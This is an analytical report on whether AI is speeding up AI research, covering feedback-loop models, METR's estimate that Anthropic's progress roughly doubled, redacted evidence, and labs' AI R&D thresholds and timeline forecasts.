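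When progress speeds up, discoveries get harder sooner. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, β is 1, and software progress has run at three times its usual speed for three months. Researchers have made nine months' worth of progress, so they are six months ahead. Discoveries are now the square root of three, or 1.7, times as hard as they would have been at the old pace. To offset this with labour alone, researchers would need to triple their labour again, from nine times the usual amount to 27 times.

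Cotra makes a smaller allowance, raising her estimate from a range of 4 to 9 to about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

On the harsher assumption, a full year at triple speed would require 729 times the labour. Staff at Anthropic have informally reported an uplift of about 12, so if software progress did run at triple speed for a year, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The difficulty of making discoveries may rise more slowly than β = 1 implies, labour may have more weight than assumed, or experiment compute may have grown faster than usual.

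### The condition for a self-sustaining cycle

A self-sustaining cycle has to keep speeding up even if the supply of chips stops growing. In the example with eight doublings of effective compute a year, the two from training compute would then stop, leaving at first the six from software. After that, the pace would depend on how much each software improvement helped produce the next.

At fixed compute, progress speeds up if each doubling of software efficiency increases research effort by a larger factor than it increases the difficulty of the next doubling. If difficulty doubles each time (β = 1), research effort has to more than double.

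Cunningham and colleagues roughly quantify this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that β is 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. A cycle would then sustain itself if each extra ECI point raised research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the condition.

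They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Compounding 9% per point over 16 points gives the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026.

The table assumes that the last doubling of software efficiency took 12 months and that research effort rises only when each doubling is complete.

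| Gain in effort per ECI point | Gain in effort per doubling | Time for the next three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.47 times | 16, 22 and 30 months |
| 20% | 2.27 times | 10.6, 9.3 and 8.2 months |

The cycle fades with a gain of 9%, although software efficiency still rises eightfold in under six years. If the gain is 20%, each doubling takes less time than the last.

This result is sensitive to the growth estimates used. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled, β would be about 0.5 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough.

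But 9% is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that four times the labour produces four times the research effort. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight and compute is fixed, four times the labour only doubles research effort, a gain of 4.4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the staff overstated their gain. So the cycle was probably too weak to sustain itself over that period, even with the lower threshold. However, these figures are averages, and newer models probably add more to research per point than older ones did.

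The condition also applies only to skills that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms and at other verifiable work, while its usefulness in the wider economy improves much more slowly. A general index could understate this acceleration.

AI progress could speed up sharply at first even if the feedback loop later weakens. The research organisation Forethought estimated that full automation would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

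### Limited experiment compute

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, extra labour can speed up software progress without limit. With equal weights and fixed experiment compute, 100 times the labour makes progress ten times as fast, and 10,000 times the labour makes it 100 times as fast. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to a cycle driven by software alone. O'Shei (2026) makes a similar point in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, a reply to Cotra.

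A formula with a lower elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute allows for this. The elasticity is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula. If it is 0.8 and the weights are equal, research effort is:

R = (0.5 × L^(−1/4) + 0.5 × E^(−1/4))^(−4)

With E fixed at 1, the first term shrinks toward zero as labour grows, so R can never exceed 16.

| Software speed-up | Labour needed, elasticity 1 | Labour needed, elasticity 0.8 |
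|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 14 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | About 4,100 times |
| 20 times | 400 times | Impossible |

The two formulas give fairly similar results at a threefold speed-up, so it is hardly possible to distinguish them using data from a modest acceleration. Without extra experiment compute, software progress could at most double at an elasticity of 0.5, so the tripling in Cotra's calculation would be impossible.

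Historical data do not settle the question, since Whitfill and Wu got conflicting answers from two versions of their model. AI labour also competes with experiments for chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share started at 0.1%, it would have reached 10% and could not grow 100-fold again.

More AI labour may also yield less than the same amount of human labour. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. An AI agent found its first gains much more cheaply, but made almost no further gains after spending a few thousand dollars. The agent's result comes from a single run on one task, but it suggests that buying more AI labour is a poor substitute for a better model.

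### Methods that need scale and runs that take months

Some improvements work only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining software improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A represents the quality of methods and T represents training compute. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T rises too. In that case, AI researchers could discover excellent methods but have to wait for more chips to benefit from them.

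The pattern may instead reflect what companies chose to look for. A company that expects to have four times as much compute next year has little reason to study methods that suit small runs. If its compute stopped growing, it could direct research toward those methods, as academic laboratories already do. This weakens the objection, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Long training runs also limit how soon one model can help build the next. Suppose each new model takes three months of research and then three months of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, a new model takes 3.3 months instead of six, so new models appear only 1.8 times as often. A developer could shorten the runs, because doubling software efficiency lets it reach the same ability in half the training time, but it would give up some of the extra capability that a full-length run would add.

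Such delays slow a self-sustaining cycle but don't necessarily stop it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* cites a July 2026 report for Epoch AI by the economist Phil Trammell. According to the report's title, limits on working in parallel could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research.

### What a measured doubling can show

If progress at a company doubles, the loop there is clearly stronger, but it is less clear which stage got stronger. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, takes METR's finding at face value and asks how much it should change his view of each stage.

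| Stage | Davidson's update | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A higher ECI gives more research labour | Much stronger than he thought | How much of the speed-up came from AI labour |
| More labour gives more research effort | Slightly stronger | Whether experiment compute becomes a bottleneck later |
| More effort gives a higher ECI | A bit stronger | How much easier progress became for other reasons |

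His largest update is about labour. Capability rose by about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, which seems to have added far more labour than he would have expected. At 14 ECI points a year, that is a rise of 28 points. If labour rose tenfold over that range, as Cotra's figure suggests, the gain was about 9% per point, close to Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate. This is again a gain in labour rather than in total research effort, so even a tenfold uplift would not show that the cycle could sustain itself at fixed compute.

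The doubling is weaker evidence about bottlenecks. Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so the doubling counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. Davidson first wrote that it ruled out strong bottleneck views, but he softened this claim six days later. He still finds it plausible that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, as in the formula with an elasticity of 0.8. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but wasn't confident. Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

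Progress may also have become easier for reasons unrelated to AI labour. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If AI supplied little extra labour, progress sped up either because the same effort now produces more, which would also strengthen the cycle, or because another input, such as hiring or experiment compute, grew faster than usual.

Davidson concludes that full automation is probably closer than he had thought, and that an intelligence explosion following it is moderately more likely but far from certain. The evidence for the first conclusion is much better, because the doubling happened while compute was still growing.

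### What the model needs and who can see it

Anyone can do the arithmetic, but most of the recent inputs are inside the companies.

| Quantity | What outsiders have | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | Estimates of four- to fivefold a year since 2010 | Reliable figures for most models since 2024 |
| Growth in software efficiency | Estimates from threefold to tenfold a year | Recent estimates, which need the missing training compute |
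| Human research labour | Total staff, which grew two- to threefold a year at leading companies | The number of researchers and engineers |
| Experiment compute | Total compute spending and a few estimates of its division | How the division changes over time |
| Compute for AI researchers | OpenAI's 100-fold growth in its share | Spending on it, at any company |
| Gain in research effort from a better model | Surveys and rough inferences | A direct measurement |

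Total spending can't replace the missing figures for experiment compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes serving customers as well as research. Even within research, Denain and Wu explain, the training run for a released model comes only after experiments, synthetic data generation and training models that the company never releases. One estimate for OpenAI in 2024 put final training runs at 10% of its research compute. Anthropic has released a snapshot of how it allocates its own compute. Regular figures would show whether experiment compute increased as researchers got faster, which Tadepalli's objection depends on.

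Even the companies may not know the last quantity in the table. Two METR researchers call the effect of better models on the rate of software progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

Companies could at least learn how far labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of each, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Answers of 1.4 times, 1.4 times and 2 times would support Cotra's equal weights. If doubling either one alone gave only 1.1 times the progress but doubling both gave twice as much, a shortage of compute would soon hold back faster researchers.

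## Whether AI progress has sped up and whether AI is the cause

The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. It measures the speed of progress directly, while most other metrics track things that might increase it. It counts only improvements in models, so unneeded code and unproductive experiments don't raise it.

The acceleration factor depends heavily on which earlier period is used for comparison. If a company's best score on a capability index rose by 5 points in 2023, 10 in 2024, 15 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, its acceleration factor for 2026 would be 2 compared with 2025, 3 compared with 2024 and 6 compared with 2023. The company could accurately report 2 to seem cautious or 6 to impress investors.

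### Choosing the break point

Real model scores are scattered, so an analyst also has to decide when the old trend ended and the new one began. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published trends for its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that announcement, gives results for two possible break points.

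| Break point | Points a year before | Points a year after | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both rows use the same scores. The earlier slope hardly changes because it covers a long run of models. The later slope more than doubles because the second row measures it over only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A two-point overestimate of Mythos Preview's score would add about 12 points a year to a slope measured over two months, but only two points a year to one measured over a full year.

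Analysts can also mistake a chance jump in scores for a change in trend if they choose the date of the break after seeing the chart. Epoch AI used a stricter test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, only to the scores of earlier models. It then checked how well each curve predicted the scores of later models, mainly over the next six months.

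On three of four metrics, Epoch AI got the best predictions by fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate. The fourth metric, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, Epoch AI had only one year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

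That speed-up began in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. If the earlier period ends before the speed-up began, the acceleration factor includes the gains from reasoning models as well as any gains from AI's later contributions to research.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the factor inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to test the models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

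Most of the team judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's progress was probably running at about double its average pace between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They based this judgement partly on evidence they could not publish and partly on AECI, which gave different answers under different assumptions:

| Analysis of index scores | Acceleration factor |
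|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

A factor of 1.9 means that the year to October 2026 brought nearly two years of progress at the old rate. But the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for errors in the models' scores, not for the choice of which models to include or how to build the scale.

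The scale matters because the data don't determine how far apart the hardest tasks are in difficulty. Anthropic's recent gains are all near the top of the scale. If the gaps between tasks there are 30% smaller than the main analysis assumes, the estimated acceleration factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.3. Brinsa reports that alternative assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration to explain, so the index scores are weaker evidence of acceleration than the 95% interval suggests.

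METR gave two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, making its recent speed-up look too large, which would support a factor closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including the others would distort the comparison and a factor closer to 1.9 would be more plausible. Nothing METR published rules out either explanation.

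### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

| METR's conclusion | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public models have improved faster since late 2025 | Yes, with their own tests or the public ECI |
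| Unreleased models kept to the faster trend | They can replot the published scores but not rerun the tests |
| Training compute did not start growing faster | Hardly, because they lack reliable figures for recent models |
| AI causes most of the current acceleration | No, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |
| No major bottleneck is in sight for the next year | No, for the same reason |

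The conclusions that matter most for a self-improvement cycle are therefore the hardest to check. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions had this effect, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The danger of speeding up other laboratories is real, but Congress or a few more evaluators could read the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena it.

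Even full access might not settle the matter. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

The process had other weaknesses. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague review that person's work. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions.

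Anthropic also had reasons to care about the result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. A high figure might attract investors and support the case for regulation, so it is hard to say which way these interests would have biased the redactions.

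### How much of the acceleration AI causes

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Some of the public support for it comes from interviews. One researcher said some ideas used to go untested because coding each one could take up to two days, but with AI people now try far more of them. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but the interview doesn't show how many of the extra experiments led to better models. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

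The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring. One researcher favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Growth in research staff or chips can explain an acceleration in AI progress only if that growth has itself sped up. If a company doubled its research staff every year both before and after October 2025, hiring was already contributing to the earlier rate of progress and doesn't explain why the rate rose.

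METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI could still be the cause of most of the acceleration a year later. For example, a new training method might speed up progress for a while and then stop yielding gains, while AI does a growing share of the work that sustains the faster pace. Cotra reads the report roughly this way, but notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

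Tadepalli argues that AI's share of the speed-up is below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute can grow faster even if training compute doesn't. Tadepalli uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in research effort on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%.

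His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, because Anthropic has not published how fast its experiment compute grew. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, the acceleration might not have happened without AI. But a cycle that needs ever more chips would stop speeding up if the supply of chips stopped growing. So if Tadepalli is right about the chips, his lower share is more relevant to whether the cycle could sustain itself.

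### A single jump or a new trend

Anthropic's scores could also have risen because of one unusually good model. If a company normally gains 15 points a year and a single breakthrough adds another eight, it progresses at about 1.5 times its usual rate that year and returns to normal the next. A self-improvement cycle should raise the rate of progress and keep it high.

In April, the evidence pointed to a jump in AI progress. Read by eye, Anthropic's chart showed a rise of about eight points in the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which would normally have taken about six months. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Nine days later it announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only about a point above the old trend line.

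A bigger model could explain part of that jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier, larger than Opus. However, Ryan Greenblatt's guess at Mythos's training compute, about 10²⁷ calculations, is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend.

The internal models that METR added to the chart strengthen the evidence for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz writes that with only public models, someone could still argue that there was a one-time jump at Mythos and the rate otherwise stayed the same. The later internal models don't fit that explanation. When METR includes them, the estimated acceleration is 1.9, up from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

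These models add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. dprkay points out that two of them share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the new rate. Each may be built on the same pretrained model as its public counterpart. If so, whatever made one unusually good probably helped the other too.

dprkay also had Claude redraw METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the change ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised this to 1.69. dprkay suspects that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. The data are too noisy to confirm that, but the redrawn charts are good evidence against a jump alone. They also suggest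 that part of METR's 1.9 comes from a gain that may not recur.

### More reinforcement learning

After METR published its assessment, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist offered a different explanation on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running page of comments. On the public ECI, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also roughly doubled once, in late 2025. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's acceleration, it may have caused Anthropic's too, about a year later.

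This explanation requires no new cause for a pattern that had already occurred once. It also explains why the industry's overall rate has not quadrupled. OpenAI led after its own acceleration, and Anthropic then caught up and overtook it.

The timing counts somewhat against nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's break point, so the explanation requires Anthropic to have expanded reinforcement learning substantially only later that year. That is possible, and it is consistent with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025.

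If the acceleration came only from expanding reinforcement learning, it should fade, because reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of training compute forever. If AI is doing more and more of the research, progress should stay fast or speed up further. Pretraining loss offers another way to test the two explanations, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain found that it fell much faster at OpenAI in 2026, so reinforcement learning can't explain all of that company's recent progress. Larger pretraining runs might, however, and OpenAI's pretraining losses are weak evidence about Anthropic.

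OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI doubled at a time when agents could do very little research. A doubling at Anthropic is therefore not strong evidence that AI helped, unless there is some other reason to think it did.

### Benchmarks that suit the models

A company's scores can also rise faster if its training becomes better matched to its tests. AECI depends mostly on internal benchmarks, and Anthropic's engineers know what those contain. Even if they don't train models on the questions, they might put more effort into the kinds of task the benchmarks include.

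The public ECI is a partial check on Anthropic's version. Todd noted in the spring that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend in the public ECI, though it was off trend in Anthropic's. But nostalgebraist finds that Anthropic's late-2025 break in trend also appears in the public ECI. Both can be right if Todd is using the industry's trend and nostalgebraist is using Anthropic's own, since a company can speed up relative to its own past while only catching up with its competitors.

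So the acceleration is not just a result of Anthropic choosing its own tests. It may still be limited to certain kinds of tasks. Epoch AI found acceleration in metrics dominated by programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's newest models are also harder to place on the scale because its benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

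The evidence as a whole indicates that AI progress at Anthropic has sped up, most likely to between 1.4 and 2 times the earlier rate on verifiable tasks. AI is probably now a major cause. Judging whether it is the main cause means relying on METR's reading of evidence that almost nobody else has seen.

### Anthropic's threshold

The exact factor matters because Anthropic has tied a threshold to it. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force since July 2026, Cotra explains, two conditions have to hold:

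1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. This is plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review written for security specialists, found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

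The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

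METR was right about this. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.2. METR had the private report when it judged that the models of July 15 had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The disagreement is partly about which earlier rate to use as the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher. METR also noted that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow for a period before late 2025, which would inflate the speedup factor.

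Small differences are enough to change the answer. In April, Anthropic published rates of 15.7 points a year (with Mythos Preview) and 13.6 (with Opus 4.7) for its trend up to Opus 4.6. METR's chart shows about 29 points a year since the break. That is 1.8 times the first rate and 2.1 times the second, on opposite sides of the threshold. These ratios don't account for any refitting of the index since April.

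The second condition is also ambiguous. METR's central estimates, which imply a factor of about 1.7 from AI alone, meet it if AI only has to be a plausible main cause of the doubling, but not if AI has to account for all of it.

The public evidence is not enough to show that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But the policy covers expected as well as observed progress, and it requires only a plausible link to AI. Given that wording, an estimate of 1.9 with a wide margin of error is a good reason to act as though the threshold has been met, since a factor of 1.9 warrants nearly the same precautions as a factor of 2.1.

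### What other companies' definitions require

OpenAI and Google have also written thresholds for AI R&D, which would need different measurements. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the "High" level at a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. This threshold is based on how much the model helps researchers, so a company could cross it without any measured change in the rate of progress.

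OpenAI's "Critical" level in the same version could be met in two ways. One was a superhuman research agent. The other was making a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and sustaining that pace for several months. On Anthropic's index, o3 scores 6.5 points above o1. Gaining that much every four weeks would add up to about 85 points a year, nearly three times the pace in METR's chart. Anthropic's recent progress would therefore be far below OpenAI's threshold, though close to Anthropic's own.

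Google's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. One example of reaching the acceleration threshold was AI progress running at twice its 2020–2024 rate because of help from AI. The automation threshold was a model that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

| Threshold | What a metric would have to show |
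|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the fastest earlier rate of progress, with AI a plausible cause |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | Large researcher uplift since 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research agent, or progress about five times as fast as in 2024 |
| Google, February 2025, acceleration | Substantially faster progress than in 2020–2024, with AI as the cause |
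| Google, February 2025, automation | AI doing a whole team's research at comparable cost |

Google and Anthropic mean different things by a factor of two. On the public ECI, reasoning models have improved by about 14 points a year and other models by about six. The newer rate is already 2.3 times the older one, even if people did all the research. A threshold with an early baseline therefore depends almost entirely on proving that AI caused the speedup, which is the hardest part to measure.

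### How late the signal comes

The acceleration factor is the most direct measure of whether AI progress is speeding up because it already reflects every bottleneck, such as researchers waiting for chips. It doesn't require converting benchmark scores or hours saved into an estimate of the speedup.

Detecting a faster trend takes time. At Anthropic the old and new trends differ by about 13.5 points a year, or 3.4 points after three months. Epoch AI's margin of error for a single recent model is about three points either way, so the first model or two on a faster trend would look much like a lucky result on the old one. Results from several models can reduce the error, but a company needs time to build them.

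AI's help also takes time to reach a finished model. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in results. Outside evaluation adds more delay. METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its judgement about the models of July 15 almost four months after that date. If progress had doubled in speed, that gap would have brought nearly eight months of progress at the old rate.

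Some of this delay is avoidable. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them, so it could chart progress without waiting for public launches. A company could also measure how much training compute it needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and update the figure whenever its methods improve. Such estimates of algorithmic progress should change before the scores of finished models do. METR saw estimates of this kind at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted them, along with other evidence.

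## How forecasters use the metrics and how to weigh them

Because a measured speed-up comes so late, forecasters try to predict the timing of the self-improvement cycle from metrics that change earlier. They choose an event, decide what value of a metric would correspond to it, and estimate when the metric will reach that value. Many disputes about dates arise because forecasters have chosen different events.

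### What exactly they predict

The AI Futures Project has defined three of the events that people discuss most. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for an Automated Coder. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covered a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked in his newsletter *Import AI 455* (2026) when AI R&D could happen with no human involvement. Anthropic made a forecast for "powerful AI" in March 2025, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines sceptically.

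| Event | What has to be true | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Three authors' medians: November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| SAR | A company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| TED-AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
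| AI R&D without people | An AI system could plausibly build its own successor autonomously | Over 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Powerful AI | Among other things, AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners' intellectual abilities in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

An Automated Coder could arrive while engineers are still very useful, because the definition compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. Suppose AI alone would produce 60 useful features a month, the engineers alone 40, and the two together 150. The company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, but firing them would cut its output by 60%. The definition of SAR makes a similar comparison, so even SAR is not quite full automation.

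The AI Futures Project also assumes in its forecast that nobody deliberately slows development. If governments paused AI development in 2027 and SAR arrived in 2035, the forecast would not have been wrong.

### From a metric to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model, the project's main forecasting tool, first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. It originally based this estimate only on time horizons. A forecaster chose the 80% time horizon that an Automated Coder would have, and the model converted that into effective compute.

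Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, lowered his required horizon from three years to one after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also estimated that horizons were doubling every four months. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour, so reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 11 more doublings. At that rate, horizons would reach a year in about October 2029. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, more than a year earlier, presumably because he assumed that horizons will grow faster than exponentially. Forecasters disagree strongly about that assumption, and they can't use the metric to test it in advance.

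In August the group added two other ways to set the requirement. Of the two, it prefers coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

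The table shows how the results change with the inputs. The uplift of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04 is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, which comes from METR's second trial of developers.

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift required | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
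| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | Spring 2030 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months, while varying today's uplift and its growth within plausible ranges shifts the date by about three years. Forecasting from uplift improves on forecasting from time horizons in one respect, because nobody knows whether any finite horizon would be enough. But it makes the forecast depend on uplift, which companies have barely measured.

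The other new method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecaster then guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, which weakens the agreement as evidence.

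### Adding the feedback loop

The rest of the model simulates how progress speeds up as AI does more of the coding and gradually improves at research taste, the ability to choose good directions and experiments. Since August, the model has also included the time it takes to train a new AI system before it can use better methods, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

Forecasters run the model many times with different plausible inputs. The median arrival date is the date by which half of the runs have reached the event. This can differ considerably from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, as AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains.

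For example, suppose an event is 2, 4 or 12 doublings away, and each doubling takes 3, 4 or 12 months, with all combinations equally likely. Multiplying the two medians gives 16 months. But the nine combinations give 6, 8, 12, 16, 24, 36, 48, 48 and 144 months, so the median arrival time is 24 months. A headline that compares these two figures could report an eight-month change even though the underlying forecast is the same.

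A METR researcher published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model in February. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this version as a model of timelines until near-full automation of AI R&D. Near-full automation comes later than an Automated Coder, so a date for one can't be used as a date for the other. Simplifying the model makes it easier to see which assumption produces a date, but it can't reduce the uncertainty about how much a better AI system speeds up research.

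### The November revision

METR's November estimates for Anthropic imply that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even with its most aggressive inputs. Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting SAR in seven ways.

| What the forecast extends | Date for SAR |
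|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |
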